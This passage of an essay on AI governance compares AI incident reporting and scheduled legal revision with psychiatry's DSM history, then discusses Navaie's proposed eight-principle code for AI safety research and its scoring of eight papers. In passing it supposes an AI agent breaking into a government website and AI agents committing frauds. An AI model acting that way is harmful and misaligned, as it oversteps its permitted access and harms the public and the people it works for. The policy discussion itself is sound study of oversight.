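Under the APA's plans for its next manual, clinicians would record a patient's circumstances. An AI incident report could similarly record the circumstances of the company involved. After an agent broke into a government website, for example, the report could include how long the company had tested the agent, whether it had shortened the schedule, and how close a competitor was to a release. Psychiatry's experience with such entries is discouraging, since the social explanation of depression lost influence even though DSM-III included a scale for stressful events. Information about context is more likely to matter if it has consequences, such as triggering a duty to investigate.

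Scheduled revision has a similar weakness. New York and California both provide for yearly reports that can recommend changes to their AI laws, which is sensible when tests go out of date within months. But the APA revised its manual in 1987, 1994 and 2013, and the core criteria for depression hardly changed after 1987. The people who revise a classification have often built their careers on it.

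Legislators could make a review harder to ignore by stating in advance what would trigger a change. They might agree, for instance, to reconsider the words "single incident" if separate frauds by AI agents cost more than $1 billion in a year. The history of depression is a reason to try such a rule but not evidence that it would work.

### A code for safety research

In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for research on AI safety. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, and disclose their funding and any special access to models. An independent team would try to refute major claims. The requirements would rise with the stakes. An exploratory paper would need to do little more than label its conjectures, while a claim that a company used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could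 withhold dangerous details if they publicly recorded that they had done so and why.

Navaie scored eight influential papers on each principle, from 0 for absent to 2 for fully met. All eight got 0 for complete reporting and for a structured account of uncertainty. They averaged about 0.6 for independent verification, which is poor but higher than the near-zero score Navaie describes. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same rating 83 percent of the time. This suggests that other people can apply the scale, but it doesn't show that following the code makes research more reliable. Navaie calls it "not a validated intervention" and proposes comparing what later happens to papers that follow such practices and papers that don't.

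A company that adopted the code alone would have the same problem as one that slowed down alone, because it would pay for hostile checks while its rivals did not. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require the checks for publication, or that funders set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results.

Even if the code worked, it would do more to prevent weak results than to widen the range of questions researchers ask, because it applies after they have chosen what to study.
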